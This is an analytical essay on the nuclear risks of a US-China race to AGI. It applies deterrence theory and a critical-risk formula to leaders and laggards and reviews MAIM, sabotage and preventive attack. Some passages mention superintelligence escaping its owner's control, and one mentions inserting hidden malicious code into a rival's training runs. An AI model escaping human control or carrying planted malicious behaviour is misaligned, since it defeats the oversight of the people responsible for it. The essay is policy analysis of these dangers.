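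Schelling also compared the contest to an argument between two mountaineers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, as History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts. Each wants the other to give in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Another History News Network article explains that a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of dragging both people off a cliff might be credible, even though a threat to do it for certain is not.

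In a crisis over AI, a government could put its nuclear forces on alert and send warships towards its rival's coast. A false alarm or a nervous commander might then start a war that neither government had ordered. The rival would have to decide whether its training run was worth that danger.

A rational government may also risk a war it does not want in order to show a rival how much it cares about the dispute. According to Fearon, a rival learns very little from a verbal warning alone, because a state that would never fight has every reason to issue the same warning. In July 1914 German officials discounted Russian warnings partly for this reason. An action that creates a real risk of war is more convincing, because a state that cared less would be less willing to take it.

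Brinkmanship may not prevent a state's decline for long, because even if the rival promises to stop, it may start again once the crisis is over. This is the commitment problem in another form. A state would get more lasting results by forcing its rival to give up something hard to replace, or by destroying that asset through sabotage or a missile strike. Those actions also risk nuclear war, but the risk is a side effect rather than a means of persuasion.

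### From Ellsberg's critical risk to the AI race

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out how to calculate how high a risk must be to change a state's decision. He considers whether the Soviet Union would launch an all-out nuclear attack or wait. Waiting is better for the Soviet Union if the United States does not attack, but worse if it does. Ellsberg defines the critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which the two choices are equally good for the Soviet Union.

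Suppose, using invented values, that Soviet decision-makers rate peace at 100, striking first at 20 and being struck first at 0. Striking first is then 80 points worse than peace, and being struck first is 100 points worse. The critical risk is 80/100, so they would strike only if they were more than 80 per cent sure of an American attack. If American forces were so vulnerable that Soviet decision-makers rated striking first at 90, the critical risk would fall to 10 per cent, and an ambiguous radar warning might be enough to start a war.

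Ellsberg used this method to criticise a plan to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would do great damage if the United States struck first, but they would probably not survive a Soviet first strike. They would therefore give both sides more reason to strike first, lowering each side's critical risk. Missiles on submarines would give the Soviet Union less reason to strike first, because they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

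In an AI race, a state is instead deciding whether to act against its rival's AI programme, and the nuclear danger comes mainly from acting. Here critical risk means the highest added probability of nuclear war at which a state still prefers acting to holding back. A high critical risk therefore means that a state is willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war, whereas in Ellsberg's case it was reassuring because it meant that a state would need strong evidence of an attack before it struck.

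Five quantities determine it:

- m is the chance that the harmful power shift will happen if the state holds back.
- L is the loss it would suffer from that shift.
- s is the share of that loss that its action would avert.
- k is the cost of acting apart from nuclear war, such as conventional retaliation or lost trade.
- N is the loss from a nuclear war.

If the state holds back, its expected loss is m·L. If it acts, it pays k but reduces its expected loss by s·m·L. It also adds some probability of nuclear war, r, which has an expected cost of r·N. Acting is worthwhile as long as r·N is smaller than s·m·L − k, so:

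**critical risk = (s·m·L − k)/N**

If k is larger than s·m·L, the result is negative, and the state would hold back even if there were no danger of nuclear war.

The formula uses the added risk because waiting may also be dangerous. If a strike carries a 6 per cent chance of nuclear war, and waiting carries a 2 per cent chance through later crises, the strike adds 4 percentage points.

### A worked example

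The following numbers are invented, not estimates for the United States or China. N is 1, so every other loss is a share of the loss from a nuclear war, and k is 0.05 for both states.

Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will make a decisive breakthrough. It considers this outcome 60 per cent as bad as a nuclear war, but it expects an attack to avert only 30 per cent of the loss. Its critical risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 4 per cent.

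The leader thinks it is 70 per cent likely to lose its lead. Losing would hurt it half as much as it would hurt the laggard, but the leader expects its action to avert 60 per cent of the loss. Its critical risk is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 7.6 per cent. The table shows these two results and how each changes when one of that state's values changes.

| Case | m | L | s | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
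| Laggard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Leader | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.6% |
| Leader whose action works less well | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| Laggard with more to lose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.5% |

In the first comparison, the leader is more willing to risk nuclear war, even though it has less to lose, because it is more confident that the harm is coming and that it can do something about it. The laggard would become the more willing side if the leader's action averted less than about 43 per cent of the loss, or if a rival breakthrough seemed 90 per cent as bad as nuclear war.

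Halving the effectiveness of the leader's action cuts the leader's critical risk by more than four-fifths, because the benefits have to exceed k before any nuclear risk is worth taking. A state with a strong motive may therefore accept very little nuclear risk if its rival could recover quickly from an attack.

Whether a state acts depends on how its critical risk compares with the danger of the action it is considering. The hypothetical missile strike described earlier had a 1 in 80 chance, or 1.25 per cent, of leading to nuclear use. If holding back carried no nuclear risk, all four states in the table would order that strike, though the third would be almost indifferent. If the danger were 5 per cent, only the leader in the second row and the laggard in the last row would act.

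Second-strike capability makes N very large, which lowers the critical risk. It also limits L, because even a much stronger rival could not safely invade. A laggard that trusted its nuclear deterrent would therefore have less reason to fear a rival's AGI.

But L can include more than conquest. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if it would otherwise have to pay for enough weapons to deter its rival indefinitely. A state that expected to spend a large share of its income on defending its deterrent against AI could count that spending as part of its loss.

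Nobody could measure these quantities precisely. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supported a study of four ways to assess the likelihood of deterrence failure: historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory. None of the four could draw on past wars between AGI powers. Ellsberg called his own framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The formula is most useful for checking which assumption makes one side seem more dangerous than the other.

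### Attitudes to risk

The critical risk formula assumes that decision-makers are risk-neutral, so that a 10 per cent chance of losing 1 is as bad to them as losing 0.1 for certain. Real decision-makers may be more cautious or more reckless, and they may feel losses more strongly than gains.

Attitudes to risk are central to Kim and Morrow's model in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). A rising state gradually overtakes a declining one, and at each moment the rising state can challenge the existing arrangement. If it does, the declining state can give way or resist, and war breaks out only if it resists.

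The declining state can either fight now, with the outcome it can expect from a war at its present strength, or give way and accept terms that worsen as its rival grows. It will therefore resist a challenge until some critical time and submit after that. This time comes later if war is less destructive or the decline is faster.

The rising state knows it can eventually get what it wants without fighting. It is more likely to fight early if it is willing to take risks, if it is dissatisfied with the present arrangement and if war would do it little damage. Slow growth also makes it more likely to fight early, perhaps because it then has less to gain by waiting.

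Kim and Morrow conclude that war depends on the two states evaluating its changing risks differently, and that a shift in its likely result does not push them into fighting by itself. They also see nothing special about the moment when one state overtakes the other. If both states expect the shift, they should adjust their demands to it, whether the rising state is moving towards 70 per cent or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. This contradicts the idea that a laggard becomes uniquely dangerous as it draws level.

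It is harder to say whether a cautious declining state would fight more readily than a reckless one. The lecture notes *War and Power* rework the model and find that the answer depends on the mathematical curve that represents the state's preferences. Caution usually makes the declining state resist for longer under the original curve, but willingness to take risks usually does so under another reasonable curve. The notes do not establish which curve is better, so the model gives little support to the claim that bolder decision-makers always make a declining state more dangerous.

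For very costly wars, however, the model gives the same result as the others. The formulas in the notes imply that a declining state would never resist if war cost more than about 17 per cent of the most the state could gain over the whole transition. A nuclear war would almost certainly cost more than that.

Kim and Morrow argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Large wars begin as smaller ones and grow as other powers join in, as the First World War did after Austria attacked Serbia. AI sabotage could escalate to nuclear use in the same way.

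Decision-makers' personalities can matter as well. In an article on the psychology of brinkmanship, McDermott stresses differences in their risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. A change of government could therefore alter which side was more willing to risk escalation, even if the AI race had not changed.

### Whether arsenals or interests decide who yields

The political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Robert Jervis disagree about what makes a state prevail in a nuclear crisis. Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority matters. A state with the stronger arsenal would still suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but less than its rival would. It can therefore accept more risk, and the weaker side is more likely to back down.

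Jervis thought that superiority mattered little once both sides could retaliate with devastating force. The state that cared more about the dispute would then be willing to take the greater risk, as in the auction that Fearon describes. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed this view to Schelling as well as Jervis, and summed it up as a "balance of nerves". His example was the United States, which has an economy about 15 times larger than Russia's but limited leverage over issues that Russia considers vital.

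In terms of critical risk, Kroenig's argument is mainly about N and Jervis's mainly about L. If a superior arsenal halved a state's loss from nuclear war, its critical risk would double, so the laggard in the first row of the table would accept a risk of 8 per cent instead of 4. If superiority reduced the loss by only 5 per cent, the laggard's critical risk would rise to 4.2 per cent.

They therefore disagree partly about how much superiority would reduce the damage, and about whether decision-makers would care. A government might regard the loss of 20 cities as much less terrible than the loss of 100, or it might consider both so catastrophic that the difference hardly affected its decision. Winter-Levy noted that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would probably not win in any meaningful sense.

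Jervis's argument seems stronger while both states have secure second-strike capabilities, because neither can reduce N much. Kroenig's would become more persuasive if one side's nuclear forces were small or vulnerable, for example because of its rival's progress in AI.

The United States has a larger nuclear arsenal than China, so Kroenig's argument suggests that it would accept more risk whether it was ahead or behind in the AI race. Jervis's argument suggests instead that the country with more at stake would accept more risk, and which country that is could change during the race.

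A preventive attack could also raise the stakes for its target. A state with only a moderate interest in an AI project might care much more once a foreign power had bombed the project on that state's territory. On Jervis's reasoning, the target could then be willing to run more nuclear risk than before the strike.

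## The laggard's case for stopping a rival's breakthrough

A state that is falling behind in AI may conclude that it has to attack its rival's AI programme while it still can. The best-known version of this argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. With the additions of later writers, the argument has five steps:

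1. The leader is close to a breakthrough, perhaps because its AI systems have begun to design better ones.
2. The breakthrough may give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The laggard cannot trust the leader's promises not to use that advantage against it.
4. Once the leader has the advantage, the laggard may be unable to do anything about it.
5. The laggard should therefore act now, even if doing so carries some risk of nuclear war.

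The conclusion depends on all four earlier steps. A government could agree that its rival was months from a breakthrough and still do nothing if it expected to copy the breakthrough within a year.

### Who makes the argument

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the laggard to feel threatened whether or not the leader can control its AI. A superintelligence that escaped the leader's control would endanger every country, while one that stayed under control may leave rivals helpless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their comparison of these rivals to the Aztecs facing the Spanish conquistadors. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states would disable a threatening AI project before its owner could finish it, using anything from covert interference with training runs to physical damage. If every state expected this, none would dare to race for dominance, creating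 the deterrence regime that they call MAIM.

In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proponents of MAIM predict that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by if the United States were about to gain a monopoly on power. They also think the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to gain one first. The argument therefore applies to whichever country is behind.

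In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely this is (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He separates the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other from the recommendation that they should, and divides the prediction into three claims. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leader and China the laggard.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
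| China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three claims' probabilities gives a chance of about 25 per cent that threats or attacks will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The first two claims have a joint probability of 42 per cent, which leaves about 17 per cent for the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are one researcher's judgement and treat the claims as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

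Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they worry that foreign governments might believe it is. The worst fear, which they call "trampling", is that the leader would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that feared this strongly enough could consider nuclear war a risk worth taking. They add that writers disagree greatly about the probability of a preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette at the low end.

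### Whether a breakthrough would threaten the laggard's survival

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects the second step. He argues that AGI would not free its owner from the danger of nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear-armed state without AGI could still protect its vital interests. To escape retaliation, the leader would need to build a nearly perfect defence against the laggard's nuclear weapons or destroy them all at once, which Fearon thinks nobody could count on doing.

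Such a defence would have to stop every means of delivery. If AGI produced a much better missile shield, the laggard could build missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or release underwater vehicles near the leader's ports. Fearon points out that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Hackers might disable the laggard's command systems, but only for a time, so the leader would have to launch strikes or overthrow the laggard's government before those systems recovered.

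The laggard could also resist coercion. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. A laggard facing demands on a vital matter could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons.

The laggard would be more exposed on interests less vital than its own survival. Fearon accepts that AGI could help its owner seize or hold territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. But the two sides may disagree about what is vital. If the Chinese government expected American AGI to put Taiwan permanently out of reach, it might consider that a grave loss even though China itself was safe from invasion.

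Fearon concedes that he does not know what anyone could do if AGI were able to brainwash or blackmail a country's decision-makers, though he considers universal mind control fanciful. He also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because the only rational course would then be to try to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. How strong the laggard's case looks therefore depends heavily on what its decision-makers believe AGI could do.

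The usual reply to Fearon is that the laggard will act on what it believes. The volume's editors write in their introduction that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if the strike is a technical fantasy. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

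A state that fears for its deterrent may have a reason to attack, but it also has a strong reason to repair the deterrent. Building more submarines or hiding more missiles is much safer than attacking a nuclear-armed rival. Fear of losing the deterrent should prompt an attack only if leaders expect to lose it faster than they can repair it. A slow breakthrough would give them time to adapt, so the speed of AI progress could matter more to the laggard than how far that progress goes.

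Researchers disagree widely about the chance of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney puts it at more than 50 per cent if one state develops superintelligence alone. A reader who had studied the question put it below 10 per cent, arguing that even superintelligence would struggle to undermine second-strike capability. Another reader expected rival governments to see superintelligence mainly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, as those of computers did. A government's view may therefore depend largely on which advisers it trusts.

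### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The third step is the commitment problem. Delaney argues that a rival's superintelligence would be acceptable to other states if its owner could guarantee not to dominate them and to share the resulting wealth. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might give such a guarantee and find two main obstacles.

One obstacle to a believable promise of restraint is called the power shift problem. A government usually makes a promise believable by arranging to suffer for breaking it, for example by staking its reputation on it. But a bad reputation would matter little to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive strategic advantage and then break its word.

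The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A sincere president might lose an election to someone more ambitious, or become more ambitious once domination was within reach. Chinese decision-makers would have to trust future American governments as well as the present one.

Chinese decision-makers may not be reassured that private companies, rather than the American government, are building the most powerful American systems. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

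Technical measures might be more convincing than promises. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems' rules, or make violating that sovereignty extremely difficult. Delaney suggests that an AI system could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a replacement without this safeguard. He adds that the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself so firmly.

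However, the laggard may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest note that it might doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese decision-makers put these probabilities at 50, 60 and 40 per cent, each assuming that the previous condition holds. The chance of trampling is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. If American restraint lowered the last number to 20 per cent, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. The laggard's critical risk would fall by more than half, because the other drawbacks of attacking would stay the same.

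Restraint might also need to last only a few years if the laggard expected to catch up. But it would not reduce the danger of the leader losing control of its AI. A laggard that feared a runaway superintelligence would have a reason to stop the project even if it completely trusted its rival's government.

### How much time an attack would buy

Even a laggard that accepted the first four steps would have little reason to attack if the attack achieved nothing. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was one of the earliest critiques of MAIM. Mazarr later restated the critique, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He concludes that the threat behind MAIM is not credible.

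Delaney is less sure, because computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. The two views are compatible if the laggard wants to delay its rival rather than destroy the whole industry. Damage to a few large sites might hold up a training run even if hundreds of others survived.

The leader could limit the delay by keeping copies of its models elsewhere, spreading training across several sites, or moving it underground. Its researchers would still know what they had learned. But these precautions would take time and money, and Delaney notes that this alone might help the laggard catch up.

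Corrupting the leader's AI model might do more damage than destroying a building. If the laggard inserted hidden malicious code into the leader's training runs, or merely claimed to have done so, the leader might no longer trust its own AI with military tasks. The leader would then struggle to turn its technical lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

A delay is useful only if the laggard can use the extra time. Suppose the leader is 12 months from a breakthrough and the laggard is 30 months away. An attack that delayed the leader by 6 months would leave the laggard 12 months behind instead of 18. If the leader then retaliated and delayed the laggard by 6 months too, the gap would return to 18 months, and neither country would have gained anything by risking war.

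The laggard might still accept the loss of its own AI industry in exchange for destroying its rival's. Mueller, in a note to his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A state that was behind in the race would have a less valuable AI industry to lose, so a threat to destroy that industry in return might not deter it.

The attacks that would delay a rival the most also carry the most nuclear risk. Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage, assassinations, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a wide area. He thinks the pulse could set AI development back by years, but considers each method much less likely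 than the milder ones before it.

A laggard that needed to delay its rival by only a few months could rely on hackers, while one that needed several years might have to consider using nuclear weapons. That choice would make sense only if its leaders believed a breakthrough was nearly as bad as nuclear war, because the United States could retaliate after a nuclear electromagnetic pulse just as it could after any other nuclear attack.

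### When the laggard would act

A laggard that waits until it is certain of the danger could wait too long. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. This gives the laggard a reason to act early, when its intelligence about the leader is least reliable and its fear may be mistaken.

The laggard also has no obvious threshold at which to act. Delaney notes that AI systems that speed up AI research, one natural candidate, gradually take over more of the work. The leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in small steps, without ever taking one large enough to provoke its rival. A nuclear strike, by comparison, is a distinct and unmistakable event.

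Mazarr and his colleagues think the lack of a threshold makes MAIM dangerous as well as impractical. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war. Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so deterrence worked because neither could gain from striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would constantly threaten to strike first.

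Delaney sees more room for the two sides to learn each other's limits. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would warn the United States that it was approaching China's limits and leave time to negotiate. He also thinks a vague threat can deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that no country ever would.

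The speed of the breakthrough affects whether the laggard would act. If AI improved extremely quickly, the leader might have its advantage before the laggard noticed. If AI improved slowly, the laggard could probably keep up, and the leader might never gain a decisive strategic advantage. By Delaney's reasoning, the laggard is most likely to act if the change takes months to years, because it would have time to notice the change and would still be frightened by its speed.

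Beliefs about the technology could also delay a response. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the breakthrough could take China by surprise. Scepticism would make China less willing to attack for most of the race, but if its decision-makers changed their minds late, they would have little time to consider anything other than force.

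Mazarr doubts that a single decisive moment will arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and its military and economic benefits to take years to develop. He writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. These experts consider putting AI to use as important as building the best models. If this view lasts, the Chinese government would have no reason to attack in any particular month.

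The laggard's fear of acting too late also depends on its fear of losing its deterrent. If Fearon is right, a laggard could still threaten nuclear retaliation after its rival's breakthrough, so it could wait and see what the rival did. It would be too late to act only if the breakthrough disarmed the laggard or made the rival's AI programme impossible to attack. In the second case, the laggard could no longer stop the programme but could still defend itself.

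### What the laggard could do instead

#### Follow and copy

China could let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, which Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy. Under that strategy, a preventive attack would seem counterproductive, because it would delay the research China hoped to copy. Chinese decision-makers might also doubt that the American government could control AGI built by a private laboratory, which would make losing the race less frightening.

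Spying is essential to the fast-follower strategy. Delaney points out that there may never be a large gap if the laggard can steal models until late in an intelligence explosion. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues report that some researchers think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Spying would also give the laggard a better idea of how close its rival was to a breakthrough, though what it learned might be alarming.

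A stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run it and develop it further. Delaney therefore thinks China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. American chip controls and better security would make it harder for China to catch up, and may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would also leave China with fewer options short of force.

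#### Sabotage in secret

The laggard could also try to slow its rival with attacks it could plausibly deny. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation may do little to deter a state that expects to stay hidden. The AI industry has many weak points, and an attacker can choose whichever one the defender has neglected. But he adds that an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much.

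Deniable sabotage could make an open attack less attractive by giving the laggard a less risky way to gain time. It could also make an open attack more attractive if the leader discovered the sabotage and struck back, or if the laggard grew impatient with the results. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but says neither side is likely to know in advance which attacks those are.

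#### Protect its deterrent

A laggard that mainly fears invasion or coercion could spend its money on nuclear forces rather than attack its rival's laboratories. On Fearon's account, it could do this without AGI. The leader would face more warheads and new delivery systems, but its territory would not have been attacked.

Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a system might make the laggard less willing to start a conflict, because it could reassure the government that it would be able to retaliate even if a strike killed its decision-makers. But it could also make an accidental nuclear war more likely, because a false alarm could trigger a launch.

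#### Negotiate or endure

The laggard could also offer to limit its own AI development if the leader slowed down. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to this if it were worried enough about superintelligence to attack. But an attack combined with a rapid Chinese build-up would look like a bid to take the lead and would probably provoke escalation.

Other proposals are meant to make a breakthrough less threatening. Mazarr recommends that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they disperse and protect those programmes in case the promise is broken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This advice is for the country that is currently ahead, but a laggard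 could also prepare for its rival's weapons. A government that expected to survive the breakthrough would have less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

### Sabotage as a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine why the United States and China might sabotage each other. Root begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In his version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

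To see why, suppose that each country scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it scores 4 and its victim scores 0. These numbers are illustrative and are not Root's. If China expects the United States to cooperate, China scores 4 with sabotage instead of 3 without it. If China expects sabotage, it scores 1 with sabotage instead of 0 without it. The United States faces the same choice, so both commit sabotage and score 1 instead of 3.

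Root then allows for sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is somewhat surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other for cheating. The model's results are more hopeful when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to terrorists, because these could give them a reason to cooperate.

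The basic model assumes that the race has only two players, each acting as a single decision-maker and choosing once. It also assumes that sabotage benefits the attacker. Critics of MAIM dispute this because an attack might fail, provoke severe retaliation or destroy research that the laggard wanted to copy. If those risks were large enough, the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and holding back could be the better choice.

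Root's starting model is also weak evidence about which side is more willing to risk nuclear war. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both players prefer sabotage, not just the laggard.

### When the laggard would be the more willing side

The laggard is most likely to accept more nuclear risk than the leader when several conditions hold together:

- The gap is growing, which makes the laggard the declining state.
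- The laggard's decision-makers believe that the breakthrough would endanger their government or their nuclear deterrent, and that it will come too soon for them to adapt.
- The laggard cannot follow, because it cannot copy the leader's models or lacks the computing power to use them.
- An attack would buy enough time to catch up, strengthen its nuclear forces or reach an agreement.
- Deniable sabotage seems too weak to achieve this.

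If only the first condition held, the laggard would be declining but would still have better choices than war. If all the conditions held, its decision-makers might feel they had nothing to gain by waiting. Mueller compares this with Japan in 1941, when desperation led the country into a disastrous war. The laggard might still accept only a small risk in absolute terms, because it would have to weigh the rival's breakthrough against its own destruction.

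Russia and China would each meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI development, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. But Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal, which a breakthrough would have to overcome to leave the country defenceless. China has a smaller arsenal and so may worry more about its deterrent, but it is much better placed to follow an American breakthrough with its own. China would have the strongest reason to take a nuclear risk if chip controls and tighter security stopped it from copying American AI just as that AI began to find China's submarines and mobile missiles.

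## The leader's case for protecting a lead that is closing

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. On this view, the danger is greater after the breakthrough, when the leader has AGI and sees its rival catching up.

### How the two cases compare

In their paper, Burdette and Demelash treat AGI as a political problem rather than a technical one. They assume rapid progress continues and ask what that would mean for peace between states. They first set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, then apply them to AGI, and then draw on three scenarios in which the pressure to act preventively could end in war.

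Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a later version of the paper in his newsletter. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four groups of variables:

1. The kind of power shift that the state expects.
2. How well different preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether that means war or excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

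The critical risk formula uses similar factors. The first and fourth groups determine how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The second determines how much of that harm an attack would prevent, and the third covers the downsides of attacking, including the danger of nuclear war.

The table applies these variables to the two cases. The entries are an illustration of the framework, not the two researchers' own scoring.

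| Variables | Laggard trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Power shift | Possibly enormous, but still hypothetical | Loss of an advantage the leader already has, perhaps only back to equality |
| Effectiveness | It must stop a state that is technically ahead | It must stop a state that is behind, possibly with AGI's help |
| Costs | Retaliation from the stronger side | Retaliation that AGI might limit, against a state with more to lose |
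| Inevitability of conflict | It fears demands from a stronger rival | It fears such demands only if the rival goes on to overtake it |

The leader seems to have better means and a clearer idea of what it would lose, which suggests it would be more willing to risk nuclear escalation. But the laggard may have more at stake, and someone who gave most weight to the stakes could reverse that ranking. The ranking is a structured judgement, because no state has ever had an AGI monopoly and there are no past cases to count. It is also only relative, and would be the same whether the chances of war were 2 and 1 per cent or 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.

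The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the ranking but applies it to preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. That wording fits nuclear escalation better, because a leader might bomb a data centre without wanting a war.

Clark summarizes the paper as showing that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes AGI is immensely powerful, but the sentence he quotes doesn't mention who is ahead. According to that sentence, an attack is most likely when decision-makers expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. A state that is behind could hold all those beliefs too. So if the leader is more dangerous, it must be because of what changes once one state has AGI.

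### What a monopoly changes

Before AGI exists, both governments have to guess what it could do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that this uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage decision-makers from taking great risks against a danger of unclear size and timing. A state with AGI can see what the technology does. If its AGI had sharply raised economic growth or found its rival's submarines, the government would not have to guess what the rival could do with the same technology.

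Experience with AGI could also calm the leader. AGI might take decades to change armies and economies, even if it is useful, and the leader would be the first to find out. Clark reads the RAND research as implying that slow diffusion reduces the risk of attack, because states feel they have time to catch up. First-hand knowledge would make the leader more willing to fight only if AGI proved as powerful as its enthusiasts expect.

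The leader may also have better means of attack and defence. AGI might write more effective malware, identify the few sites a rival's programme depends on, or improve missile defences. In the critical risk formula, an attack would then avert more of the harm, and a nuclear war might do the leader less damage. A laggard attacking before AGI is reached would not have this help.

This advantage would shrink as the rival caught up. Fearon points out that a leap in cyber offence should also bring a leap in cyber defence, which makes the net effect unclear when both sides have AGI. The leader would therefore be best able to act early in its monopoly, when the rival still seemed far behind, and least able to act at the end, when the threat was obvious. A government that waited for proof that its rival was close might lose its chance to act.

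The monopoly could end in several ways. Spies could steal the model. The laggard's engineers could copy it, for example by training their own model on its answers. Or the laggard's researchers could discover the method themselves, encouraged by knowing that it works. Better security would slow theft and restricted access would slow copying, but neither would prevent independent discovery. Force could in principle slow all three, since even a stolen model needs chips and electricity.

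However, an attack destroys equipment but leaves most of the knowledge intact, so the leader might have to attack again whenever the laggard rebuilt. Suppose each strike delayed the laggard by one year and carried a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war. Preserving the monopoly for five years would take five strikes, with a combined risk of about 14 per cent, so a leader that considered only the first strike would badly underestimate the risk.

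### What makes a lead last

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to study when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap that widens over time and makes it steadily harder for the laggard to compete. This advantage comes from how the two economies interact, so no single technical breakthrough marks its beginning.

AI that improves itself could make a lead permanent by causing an intelligence explosion. Even without one, a lead could become permanent through a development flywheel, in which people's use of an AI system produces data that improve the system, or a reinvestment loop, in which the leader spends its earnings on infrastructure that rivals cannot match.

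Other forces tend to close the gap. Technology spreads, and money takes time to turn into productive capital, because a leader that could afford ten new power stations would still have to build them. In RAND's simulations, across a wide range of assumptions, either these forces prevail and the two sides converge, or feedback passes critical thresholds and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

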